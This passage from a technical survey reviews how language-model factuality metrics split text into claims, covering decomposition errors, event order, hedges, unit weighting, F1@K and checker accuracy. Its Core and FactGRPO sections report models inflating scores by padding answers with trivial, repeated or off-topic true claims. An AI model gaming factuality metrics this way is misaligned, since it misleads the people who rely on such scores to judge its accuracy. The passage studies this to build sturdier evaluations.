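| Dates and times | 60.3 | 56.8 | 61.5 |
| Ranges | 48.8 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| Comparisons | 40.7 | 49.0 | 53.6 |
| All claims | 52.5 | 53.4 | 57.1 |

Both methods helped most with comparisons, where a checker needs evidence about each thing being compared. Program-FC did worse than checking the whole claim on dates and ranges, although it did better on both when the score weighted each verdict by how common it was. Unlike most checkers, the classifier always received the original claim along with the questions and evidence, so it still had any details that a split had dropped.

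V and colleagues describe claims that are split too finely and claims that are split too coarsely. In one example, the claim is that discretionary spending rose by over 20 percent in two years excluding the stimulus and by over 80 percent including it. Program-FC split this into three fragments, one of which was "If you don't include, discretionary spending has increased", which omits both the stimulus and the percentage. The final verdict was "true", an error that V and colleagues attribute to splitting too finely. However, the system reached the same wrong verdict from the whole claim, so the split can't be the only cause. ClaimDecomp kept the condition in a question about whether the increase excluded the stimulus, and its verdict was "conflicting".

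One example of too coarse a split is the claim that American families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more in tax under a Republican plan. Program-FC left it as one statement, and the verdict was "conflicting" instead of "false". According to the evidence, $794 was the average increase only among 8 million households whose taxes would rise, about 6.5 percent of the households in that part of the population. The amount is right, but the claim implies that it applies to families in general. An extractor that copies every number correctly could still miss this implication, because the claim contains no word such as "all" or "most".

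The follow-up, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025), suggests that such missing information is a large part of the problem. It keeps the same claims but collects new evidence, excluding anything published after a claim was made. It also adds search queries that a model writes after reading the professional fact-checker's article. These queries found 82 percent of the relevant evidence within the first 100 results, compared with 51 percent for the whole claim and 52 to 57 percent for decompositions based only on the claim. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers had used the same queries to decide which evidence was relevant. An automatic checker also wouldn't normally have the article.

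The verdicts improved much less than the searches. Macro-F1 was 55.3 with the whole claim, 56.5 to 57.3 with the decompositions based on the claim, and 58.9 with the queries based on the article. V and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble with ranges, thresholds and other numerical information even when they have the right evidence. The results on "conflicting" claims are weak evidence that the splits captured the different parts of a claim. F1 for that verdict rose from 31.0 to as much as 37.2 with the decompositions based on the claim, but a classifier with no evidence scored 47.4.

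### Facts about two people with one name

Every claim in a biography can be true of someone even if the biography as a whole matches no real person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a Llama 2 biography of Dick Hanley that combines a swimmer's birth in 1936 with the death in 1970 of another Dick Hanley, an American football figure. Wikipedia supports both facts, so FActScore gives the text 100 percent, but readers would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

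Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. They then changed FActScore to group facts that a reader would think concern the same person. The changed version finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against only that page. Human annotators applied both the original and changed scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

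| Model | FActScore | Score by person | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower when the facts have to belong to one person. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping people apart. These models are old and the names were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often models mix people up in ordinary use.

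Grouping can be automated, but the automated method detected less of the problem. When GPT-3.5 formed the groups and ChatGPT checked the facts, Llama's score fell by 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when people did the work. The automated method still ranked the three models in the same order as human annotators did, and its scores for individual texts had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores.

Molecular facts add an identifying detail, such as "the swimmer". This would expose the error about Hanley only if the extractor took a detail about one of the two men and added it to facts about the other.

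Grouping does not catch false causal claims, as Chiang and Lee point out. The sentence "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain" would still pass.

### True events in a false order

A text can also suggest a false cause without using the word "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing with John first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, although every event happened.

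Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account that presented the events as happening in the shuffled order. In the easiest version, 80 to 90 percent of event pairs are in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5 to 15 percent are. The test also includes accurate retellings with flashbacks, so a method can't just compare the order in which texts mention events. In a manual review of 200 false accounts, the events were unchanged in 98 to 100 percent, depending on the difficulty.

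The next table shows how well different methods separate accurate summaries from false ones. Scores are AUC percentages, where 50 is chance. FActScore, DoveScore and the whole-text judge all use GPT-4o mini.

| Method | What it checks | Average | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | atomic facts | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore | sentences | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | whole text | 64.2 | 58.6 |
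| DoveScore | facts and order of events | 65.3 | 57.9 |

FActScore does no better than chance because it gives high scores to both accurate and false accounts. A stronger checker would not fix this, because it would still be checking a list of true facts. Stronger models can help when they judge the whole text. Among the Qwen3 models in the study, the average rose from 50.9 for the smallest to 63.5 for the largest, so current models would probably beat these 2025 results.

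DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' proposed remedy. It separates events from descriptions whose order doesn't matter, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. After checking each fact, a model puts the supported events in the order given by the source and again in the order given by the text. The score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where *S*<sub>*E*</sub> is the share of events that are supported, *S*<sub>*EO*</sub> the share of event pairs in the right order, *S*<sub>*D*</sub> the share of descriptions that are supported, and α the share of all facts that are events. Suppose a text contains six true events and two true descriptions, and 5 of the 15 event pairs are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 100 percent. DoveScore gives it 0.75 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 1, or 75 percent.

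The formula weights every pair of events equally, so reversing a cause and its effect lowers the score no more than swapping two unrelated events. In a long story, a single reversal barely changes the score. This may be one reason DoveScore does worse than the whole-text judge on the hardest version. The formula would also fail to detect a false "because" between events that are in the right order.

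Another approach is to extract the facts one at a time. In *Fact in Fragments*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for neglecting causal dependencies in the original claim. Their extractor receives the claim and the facts already checked, with the verdict and reasons for each, before it writes the next fact. A model then combines all the results into a verdict on the whole claim. This gives the system more chances to detect a connection, but the procedure doesn't require it to check a cause or a sequence separately.

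### Conditions, hedges and attribution

Phrases such as "may have" and "critics said" limit what a writer is claiming. "Critics said the bridge was unsafe" doesn't entail that the bridge was unsafe, so an extractor that drops the first two words attributes the critics' opinion to the writer. If the extractor keeps those words, the reported statement can go unchecked. "Critics said the vaccine contains microchips" is supported if any critics said so, whether or not the vaccine contains them. Checking only the attribution is reasonable for a grounding score, since a summary should report who said what. For a factuality score, the reported statement may need to be checked too, especially if the text gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

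Dropping a hedge such as "may" when splitting a sentence can turn a cautious, accurate statement into a false claim. But if the hedge is kept, the claim is so weak that little evidence could contradict it, and a model could avoid errors by hedging everything.

Existing extractors handle hedges and attributions differently. VeriScore's Kevin Garnett example keeps the attribution. Tran and colleagues split off causes but keep reporting verbs. TriQua, by Liu and colleagues, can record where a piece of information comes from in a qualifier, and it keeps "may" inside the relation. AtomEval counts the loss of words such as "may" as a loss of meaning but gives no separate rate for it. None of these studies shows how often extraction preserves hedges or attributions.

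A condition may be lost because the whole sentence containing it is left out. VeriScore excludes hypotheticals, and *DecMetrics* (2025), a method for scoring decompositions, uses VeriScore to filter its claims and gives hypotheticals as an example of unverifiable content. But some conditional statements can be checked. For example, a checker could use medical evidence to assess a warning that two medicines are dangerous if taken together.

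The table below shows what meaning each form of unit loses. "Cannot hold" means the format has no way to attach the meaning to a statement. "Dropped" means the format could hold the meaning, but published rules, examples or tests show extractors losing it or moving it to a separate unit. "Kept" means rules or published examples preserve the meaning, though hardly anyone has measured how reliably. "Varies" means the evidence differs between extractors.

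| Kind of meaning | Entities | Bare triples | Triples with qualifiers or modifiers | Atomic facts | Self-contained claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | cannot hold without "absent" labels | no evidence | kept | no evidence | kept |
| Amount | cannot hold | kept | kept | varies | kept |
| "Most", "all" | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | no evidence | no evidence |
| Time | cannot hold | dropped | kept | kept | kept |
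| Comparison | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | no evidence | no evidence |
| "Only" | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | no evidence | no evidence |
| "Or" | cannot hold | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence |
| Condition ("if") | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Cause | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | dropped | kept |
| Order of events | cannot hold | no evidence | kept within one fact | dropped | no evidence |
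| Hedging ("may") | cannot hold without "uncertain" labels | no evidence | kept | no evidence | varies |
| Attribution ("critics said") | cannot hold | no evidence | kept | kept | kept |
| Which of several people with one name | cannot hold | no evidence | no evidence | dropped | varies |

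## How the number of units enters the score

An extractor can preserve the meaning of every sentence and still change the score, because it decides how many units each statement becomes. Suppose it turns statement *i* into *n*ᵢ units and the source supports a share *s*ᵢ of them. The statement then contributes *n*ᵢ*s*ᵢ supported units, and factual precision is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

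This is an average of the shares, weighted by the number of units in each statement. A statement that the extractor splits into six units counts six times as much as one it leaves whole, even if the unsplit one is what the reader needed.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two systems describe an invented bridge that carries only cars. System A writes: "The Halden Bridge is a 400-metre steel arch bridge that Ida Berg designed for the army and that opened in 1932. It carries trains." The first sentence is true and contains six details (length, material, type, designer, client and year). System B writes: "The Halden Bridge is made of steel. It opened in 1932. It carries trains."

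| | Split by sentence | Split by detail |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1/2 (50%) | 6/7 (86%) |
| System B | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |

System B scores higher when the units are sentences, and System A scores higher when they are details. Both systems make the same single error, which appears in both lists. Which ranking is better depends on whether the reader values A's four extra details.

Some algebra shows when the split matters. The formula for precision can also take the form

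$$P = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, s)}{\bar{n}}$$

where *s̄* is the plain average of the shares, *n̄* is the average number of units per statement, and the covariance is positive if the statements with the most units are also the best supported. For System A split by detail, *s̄* is 0.50 and the second term adds 0.36. If an extractor splits every statement into the same number of units, the second term is zero. Fine splitting therefore does not distort the weights by itself, but uneven splitting does if it is related to which statements are true. The shares can change as well, through partial credit like that in the earlier example about Ana Ruiz.

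Researchers face a similar choice when they score several answers together. FActScore averages over answers, so a long biography counts as much as a short one. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 230 financial requests and pooled all of each agent's claims to calculate its error rate, so an answer with 120 claims has four times the weight of an answer with 30.

### Repeated and trivial units

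Overlapping units, such as SAFE's four claims about Longwood House, give extra weight to the information they repeat, and Song and colleagues warn that this can distort the final score. TriQua removes duplicate units, which Liu and colleagues found brings the denominator closer to human annotation. It does not address cases where one claim implies another without repeating it.

A model can exploit this. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated statements. The table shows the percentage of supported units before and after they applied their remedy, Core.

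| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial statements | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated statements | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial statements | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated statements | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 can produce few true facts about most people, but its trivial statements score well above Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition raises GPT-2's score less, probably because a model has to produce at least one true claim before it can repeat it.

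Core works between the extractor and the checker. It gives each unit a weight *w*ᵢ for how informative it is, then chooses which units to keep by solving

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if unit } i \text{ entails unit } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if Core keeps unit *i*. Another condition requires a minimum share of the chosen units to follow from the sentences they came from. To set the weights, Core uses a list of statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A small model estimates how probable each unit is given that list, and the weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A unit that follows from the list gets no credit. The chosen units then go to the checker, and each counts equally in the score.

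For example, an extractor may produce "Michael Collins was a pilot", "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot" and a longer claim that adds Apollo 11 and 1969. Each longer claim entails the shorter ones, so Core can keep only one, and the weights favour the longest. Core can also select a combined claim over its separate parts. Suppose a text says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails. One of the two must be true, so scoring an ordinary list of claims can give the text partial credit for a guess. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero. However, a nearly correct combined claim loses its partial credit too.

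In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in good biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

These tests show that Core resists padding, but they don't show that its scores for ordinary text are more accurate, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare those scores with human ones. Core lowered the SAFE score for Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, and it is unclear which figure is more accurate. Core's scores also depend on small models that judge entailment and probability.

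### Long answers and the main point

A false main point, like the one about Jupiter's density, lowers precision less when an answer includes more correct statements, even if those statements are informative. Precision is 90 percent with nine correct statements and 95 percent with 19. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) measures this effect by recalculating FActScore's precision after each successive claim. Answers with wrong key information start with low scores that rise as the answers get longer.

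But models also tend to make more mistakes when they have to write more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports precision of 94.5 percent for 100-word biographies, 92.2 percent for 200 words and 90.5 percent for about 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects, precision fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent between 100 and 500 words. Longer responses can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether the extra sentences are easy filler or harder facts.

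Another option is to weight errors by severity. Zhou and colleagues deduct 3 points for an error that doesn't affect what the user asked for, 12 for one that weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation. Several false claims with the same cause count as one error. To test this, they chose pairs of answers whose order changed when these deductions were included. Financial experts agreed with the new order for 66.1 percent of the pairs and with the old one for 19.9 percent. A flat deduction of 8 points per hallucinated claim matched the experts' judgments only 54.7 percent of the time. This is good evidence for weighting errors by severity, at least in finance, although the scores also include marks for reasoning and completeness.

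### Recall and F1@K

Since a single safe claim can get perfect precision, many studies combine precision with *recall*, which measures how much of what a good answer should contain is actually there. For an open question, there is usually no complete list of what that is. For SAFE, Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number, *K*. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains it as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. If a text has *T* units, of which the source supports *S*, then

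$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and F1@K is zero if *S* is zero. Once a text has *K* supported claims, further ones no longer increase recall. VeriScore's final score is the average F1@K over all prompts in a domain. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers for that domain.

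The extractor now affects both precision and recall. If a text has no more than *K* supported units, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*K* + *T*), so each extra supported unit raises the score through both. In the bridge example, the median number of units is 2.5 when the texts are split by sentence and 5 when split by detail.

| | *K* | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by sentence | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
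| Split by detail | 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The ranking reverses again, with B's lead growing from 17 points to 28 and A's from 19 to 42.

Setting *K* to the median gives some protection against differences between extractors. If a different extractor doubles the number of units in every text, *S*, *T* and *K* all double and F1@K stays the same. With a fixed *K*, the finer split would raise recall. But the median makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. That removes the dependence on other models, but the count still rises when an extractor splits more finely.

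Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, go back to a list. They retrieve documents about the question, extract reference facts from them and remove near-duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic, and a weighted sum of the two ratings gives an importance score. Recall is then

$$\text{Rec}^{w} = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[\,f_k \text{ is covered}\,]}{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

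where *f*ₖ is a reference fact and imp(*f*ₖ) is its importance. As in the Pyramid method, splitting the answer more finely earns no extra recall because the reference list stays the same. An extractor still decides how finely to split the documents behind that list, however.

Their results show that making more claims doesn't necessarily cover more of the reference facts. On LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Without importance weights, Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4 against 42.6 percent) and its precision was 10 points lower (28.6 against 38.6 percent). The precision figures may be too low, though. No model's precision was above 14.1 percent on biographies, so the retrieved evidence probably covered only a small part of what the models wrote.

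### When one bad unit fails the whole text

An all-or-nothing rule removes the weights altogether. Splitting a true sentence into six true units earns nothing extra, and splitting a false one into several false units costs nothing extra. Length still matters a lot, because every additional claim is another chance to fail. If each of *n* claims had the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, the share of texts with at least one error would be

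$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and one wrong claim fails the whole text, then 18 percent of texts with ten claims would fail, and 64 percent of texts with fifty. A checker that wrongly rejects 2 percent of true claims would likewise fail 64 percent of accurate texts with fifty claims.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares error rates by claim and by answer for eight systems that search legal texts before answering. Each system combines one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four language models. The table shows results for four of the systems on 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it.

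| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

The last system's rate is 9.5 percent by claim and 48.3 percent by answer. Of its 149 answers, 72 contained at least one hallucinated claim, and 38 of those contained just one. The formula gives a rate by answer of about 60 percent, which is too high partly because several errors often occur in the same answer. BM25 with GPT-4 has the second-lowest rate of all eight systems by claim but the third-highest by answer. A smaller share of its claims are false than with E5 and Mixtral, but it writes more than twice as many claims.

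Das and colleagues also report rates that count only contradicted claims. For several systems, these rates are higher than the ones that also count unsupported claims. That shouldn't be possible if both use the same labels, so the contradicted-only rates are hard to interpret.

Newer models show the same difference between the two rates. Among the 18 agents that Zhou and colleagues tested, 0.03 to 2.38 percent of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9 to 47.0 percent of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. A claim counted as hallucinated only if it was missing from the material the agent retrieved and other evidence refuted it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in an agent program called Pi, and another agent, DuMate, each had hallucinated claims in 41.7 percent of their answers. DuMate's rate per claim was almost four times as high (2.38 against 0.62 percent), but DeepSeek made 126.8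 claims per answer and DuMate made 38.7.

Length has a similar effect within a single model. Zhou and colleagues divided Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims. From the group with the fewest claims to the group with the most, the share of answers with at least one false or unconfirmed claim rose from 43 to 81 percent, while the share of claims that were false or unconfirmed stayed between 3.6 and 4.6 percent. Length may also help explain the reversal between o3 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's chart. On average, o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response and GPT-4o made 6.8. Since their error rates were nearly equal, o3 also made slightly more incorrect claims.

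Both rates are necessary. A lawyer who will rely on the whole answer needs to know how often answers contain an error, while someone who will check each claim separately may care more about the error rate per claim.

The strict rule can also serve as a training signal. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction anywhere in a response and 0 otherwise, so padding can't compensate for an error. A model could still earn the reward by saying very little, so the method also penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

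### The same answers scored in different ways

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, applied five published training methods to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored its long answers with VeriScore. The prompts were 495 requests for biographies and 253 factual instructions from a set called Alpaca-Fact. None of the methods clearly improved the model, and several scoring choices made a bigger difference than the training.

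When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, VeriScore's extractor produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The weights can therefore change between runs even if the text, prompt and extractor stay the same.

The next table shows how four other choices changed the score. Each row compares two ways of scoring the same model. FAITH is a training method that made the model answer mostly in single words.

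| Choice | Model and prompts | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or exclude responses with no claims | FAITH, Alpaca-Fact | precision | 0.101 or 0.781 |
| *K* = 5 or *K* = 29 | untrained model, biographies | F1@K | 0.442 or 0.331 |
| Keep or remove irrelevant claims | untrained model, Alpaca-Fact | precision | 0.618 or 0.491 |
| Check against web search or Wikipedia | untrained model, biographies | precision | 0.351 or 0.140 |

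No verdict changes in the first row. VeriScore gives a response without claims a precision of zero, and the two figures imply that only about one in eight of FAITH's responses contained a claim. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision of all the methods (0.374) with an average of 0.6 claims per response. Its F1@K was by far the lowest, because recall penalizes such short answers.

The values of *K* come from different groups of models. In a group of twelve that included five versions of FAITH, the many short answers pulled the median down to 5, while the median for a single model was 29. Changing *K* moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses, whereas the methods that gave long answers differed by less than 0.05 at *K* = 20. After irrelevant claims were removed, FactGRPO beat the untrained model on biographies by only 0.017. This difference was significant at *K* = 20 but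 not at *K* = 23.

VeriScore gives credit for any true claim, even an irrelevant one. In FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the reward is mainly *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. One supported claim gives 1/2 and thirteen give 13/14, so the reward rises with the number of claims even when every claim is supported. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This response didn't answer the question but received a factuality reward of 0.93. The full reward includes a small term for relevance, which made no measurable difference in this experiment.

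Core's basic version would not reliably solve this problem, since a fact about garden design can be informative and appear only once. Jiang and colleagues address it by multiplying each unit's weight by a judgment of whether its sentence is relevant. Amatya and colleagues' filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for methods that gave long answers. It probably removed too much. Two of the researchers audited 300 claims, and where they agreed with each other, they agreed with 99 percent of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one.

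The choice of evidence affected precision more than the training method did. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that gave long answers, and changed their ranking. With web search, the largest gap between the untrained model and any of these methods was 7 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

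The audit also found errors in the units and verdicts. Both researchers judged that 24 of the 300 units were not claims. Elsewhere, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from an answer about the singer Mindy Smith and counted them as supported. Where the two researchers agreed about the web evidence, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore's precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

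Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, often with much less computation than the original studies, so their results are weak evidence against the methods. The evidence about scoring is stronger because it comes from scoring the same responses in different ways.

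## When splitting helps or harms the checker

A short claim is usually easier to judge than a paragraph, because the checker has fewer details to compare with the evidence. But each extra claim is another chance for the extractor to distort the text, for the search to miss the right page, or for the checker to make a mistake. Whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate depends on which effect is larger, and published experiments have produced conflicting results.

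### How small errors add up

The earlier formula for all-or-nothing verdicts, where one failed unit fails the whole text, also covers mistakes in checking. Let *a* be the chance that a true unit fails, whatever the cause, and *b* the chance that a false unit passes. If these mistakes are independent of each other, then for a text with *n* units

$$P(\text{accurate text passes}) = (1-a)^n, \qquad P(\text{text with one false unit passes}) = b\,(1-a)^{n-1}$$

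The table uses *a* = 5 percent and *b* = 20 percent. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two middle columns, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Units | Accurate texts that pass | Texts with one false unit that fail | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 87% | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 98% | 53% |

With these error rates, a checker that reads a ten-claim text whole only has to exceed 74 percent accuracy to beat the unit-by-unit check. The error rate can also easily reach 5 percent, if the extractor spoils 2 percent of units, the search fails for another 2 percent, and the checker misjudges 1 percent.

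Checking mistakes, like errors in the text, are rarely independent, since one missing web page can make several units about the same event fail. For accurate texts, the table is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. If several overlapping units repeat a false detail, the checker also gets more than one chance to catch it.

### Three checkers on four sets of texts

Hu and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 on four sets of texts with human labels. WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia, and ClaimDecomp contains political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. FELM contains ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, and BingChat contains much longer answers by Microsoft's Bing Chat. GPT-4o-mini split each text with FActScore's prompt, VeriScore's prompt or one written for WiCE. The system then searched for evidence for each unit, using Wikipedia for WiCE and Google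 for the other three sets.

The checkers were the small model AlignScore, GPT-4o-mini, and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a model trained to compare claims with documents. The harmonic-mean rule described earlier determined whether a text passed. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Texts | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
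| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
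| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

FActScore's prompt, which splits text most finely, improved AlignScore's results on all four sets but worsened those of the two better checkers every time. MiniCheck's results on WiCE fell the most. It accepted 53 percent of supported claims, down from 73 percent, and rejected 89 percent of unsupported claims, up only from 87 percent.

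GPT-4o-mini's results on FELM follow the same pattern. When it checked answers whole, it accepted 79 percent of the accurate ones and rejected 52 percent of the inaccurate ones. When FActScore's prompt split each answer into about nine units, the model accepted 47 percent of the accurate answers and rejected 68 percent of the inaccurate ones. With VeriScore's prompt, which produced about five units per answer, it accepted 69 percent of the accurate answers and rejected 66 percent of the inaccurate ones.

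AlignScore's gains are less convincing than these losses because its scores before splitting were little better than guessing and each set has only a few hundred texts. When Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.1 8B as the extractor, AlignScore's gain on WiCE became a loss (52.4), as did GPT-4o-mini's gain from VeriScore's prompt on FELM (62.5). MiniCheck's large loss on WiCE remained (70.9).

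Hu and colleagues also report that splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 on FELM from 48.1 to about 68. But accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 70. Splitting mainly made MiniCheck accept more answers, accurate or not, so its balanced accuracy rose by no more than about two points.

### Errors in the split

To see why splitting hurt, Hu and colleagues reviewed cases where the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. They found four kinds of extractor error.

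| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted context | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron, but the units leave out the reason |
| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" does not identify the bacterium |
| Over-decomposition | An answer about a fighter aircraft yields the unit "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | The text credits Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank, but the units deny that they did |

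The last example is the most harmful, since the extractor replaced a false claim with true ones. GPT-4o then labelled the errors in the other decompositions, and human reviewers agreed with it on 83 percent of a sample of 100. FActScore's prompt more often split too finely, and VeriScore's more often left something out. What counts as too fine is debatable, though. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4o to count it as an error when each continent around the Arctic Ocean gets a separate unit, but someone who wants atomic facts would consider that correct.

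When a model reviewed and rewrote the units from FActScore's prompt, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on FELM and from 49.9 to 56.7 on BingChat, slightly above its results for whole texts. Rewriting VeriScore's units raised accuracy by at most one point. The reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so some of the improvement may come from checking those texts whole.

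### Longer texts and stronger checkers

Hu and colleagues explain their results with a simple formula. Let *A*(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting lowers the complexity from *k*<sub>*o*</sub> for the original text to *k*<sub>*d*</sub> for an average unit. If *e*<sub>*r*</sub> is the chance that a single search goes wrong, and *E* is the combined chance of an error in splitting or in any of the searches, the change in accuracy is

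$$\Delta A = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

A strong checker is already accurate on the whole text, so it gains little from simpler units, and splitting still adds errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*, so we can use the formula to explain a result afterward but not to predict one.

They tested the idea by joining one to nine of BingChat's annotated claims into a text and having GPT-4o split it into a set number of units. For one-claim texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine units. For nine-claim texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six units, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. This is their best evidence that some splitting helps with long texts and that too much cancels the benefit.

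An earlier experiment in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) suggests that weak checkers do not always benefit from splitting. It used ten collections of claims and supplied the relevant documents, which removed search errors. Most claims had two to four atomic facts, and a claim passed only if all its facts did. Splitting raised balanced accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but lowered it by 1.4 for MiniCheck's best version. The largest loss, 3.3 points, was for SummaC-CV, the weakest of the eight checkers.

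MiniCheck's training data explains its loss. The data includes pairs of documents that differ by one sentence, where removing the sentence leaves a single fact in the claim without support. The model therefore learns to check every fact in a sentence without a list of them. Splitting also raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the whole test from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy, although they note that it may still help a search engine find evidence.

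### Training an extractor for a particular checker

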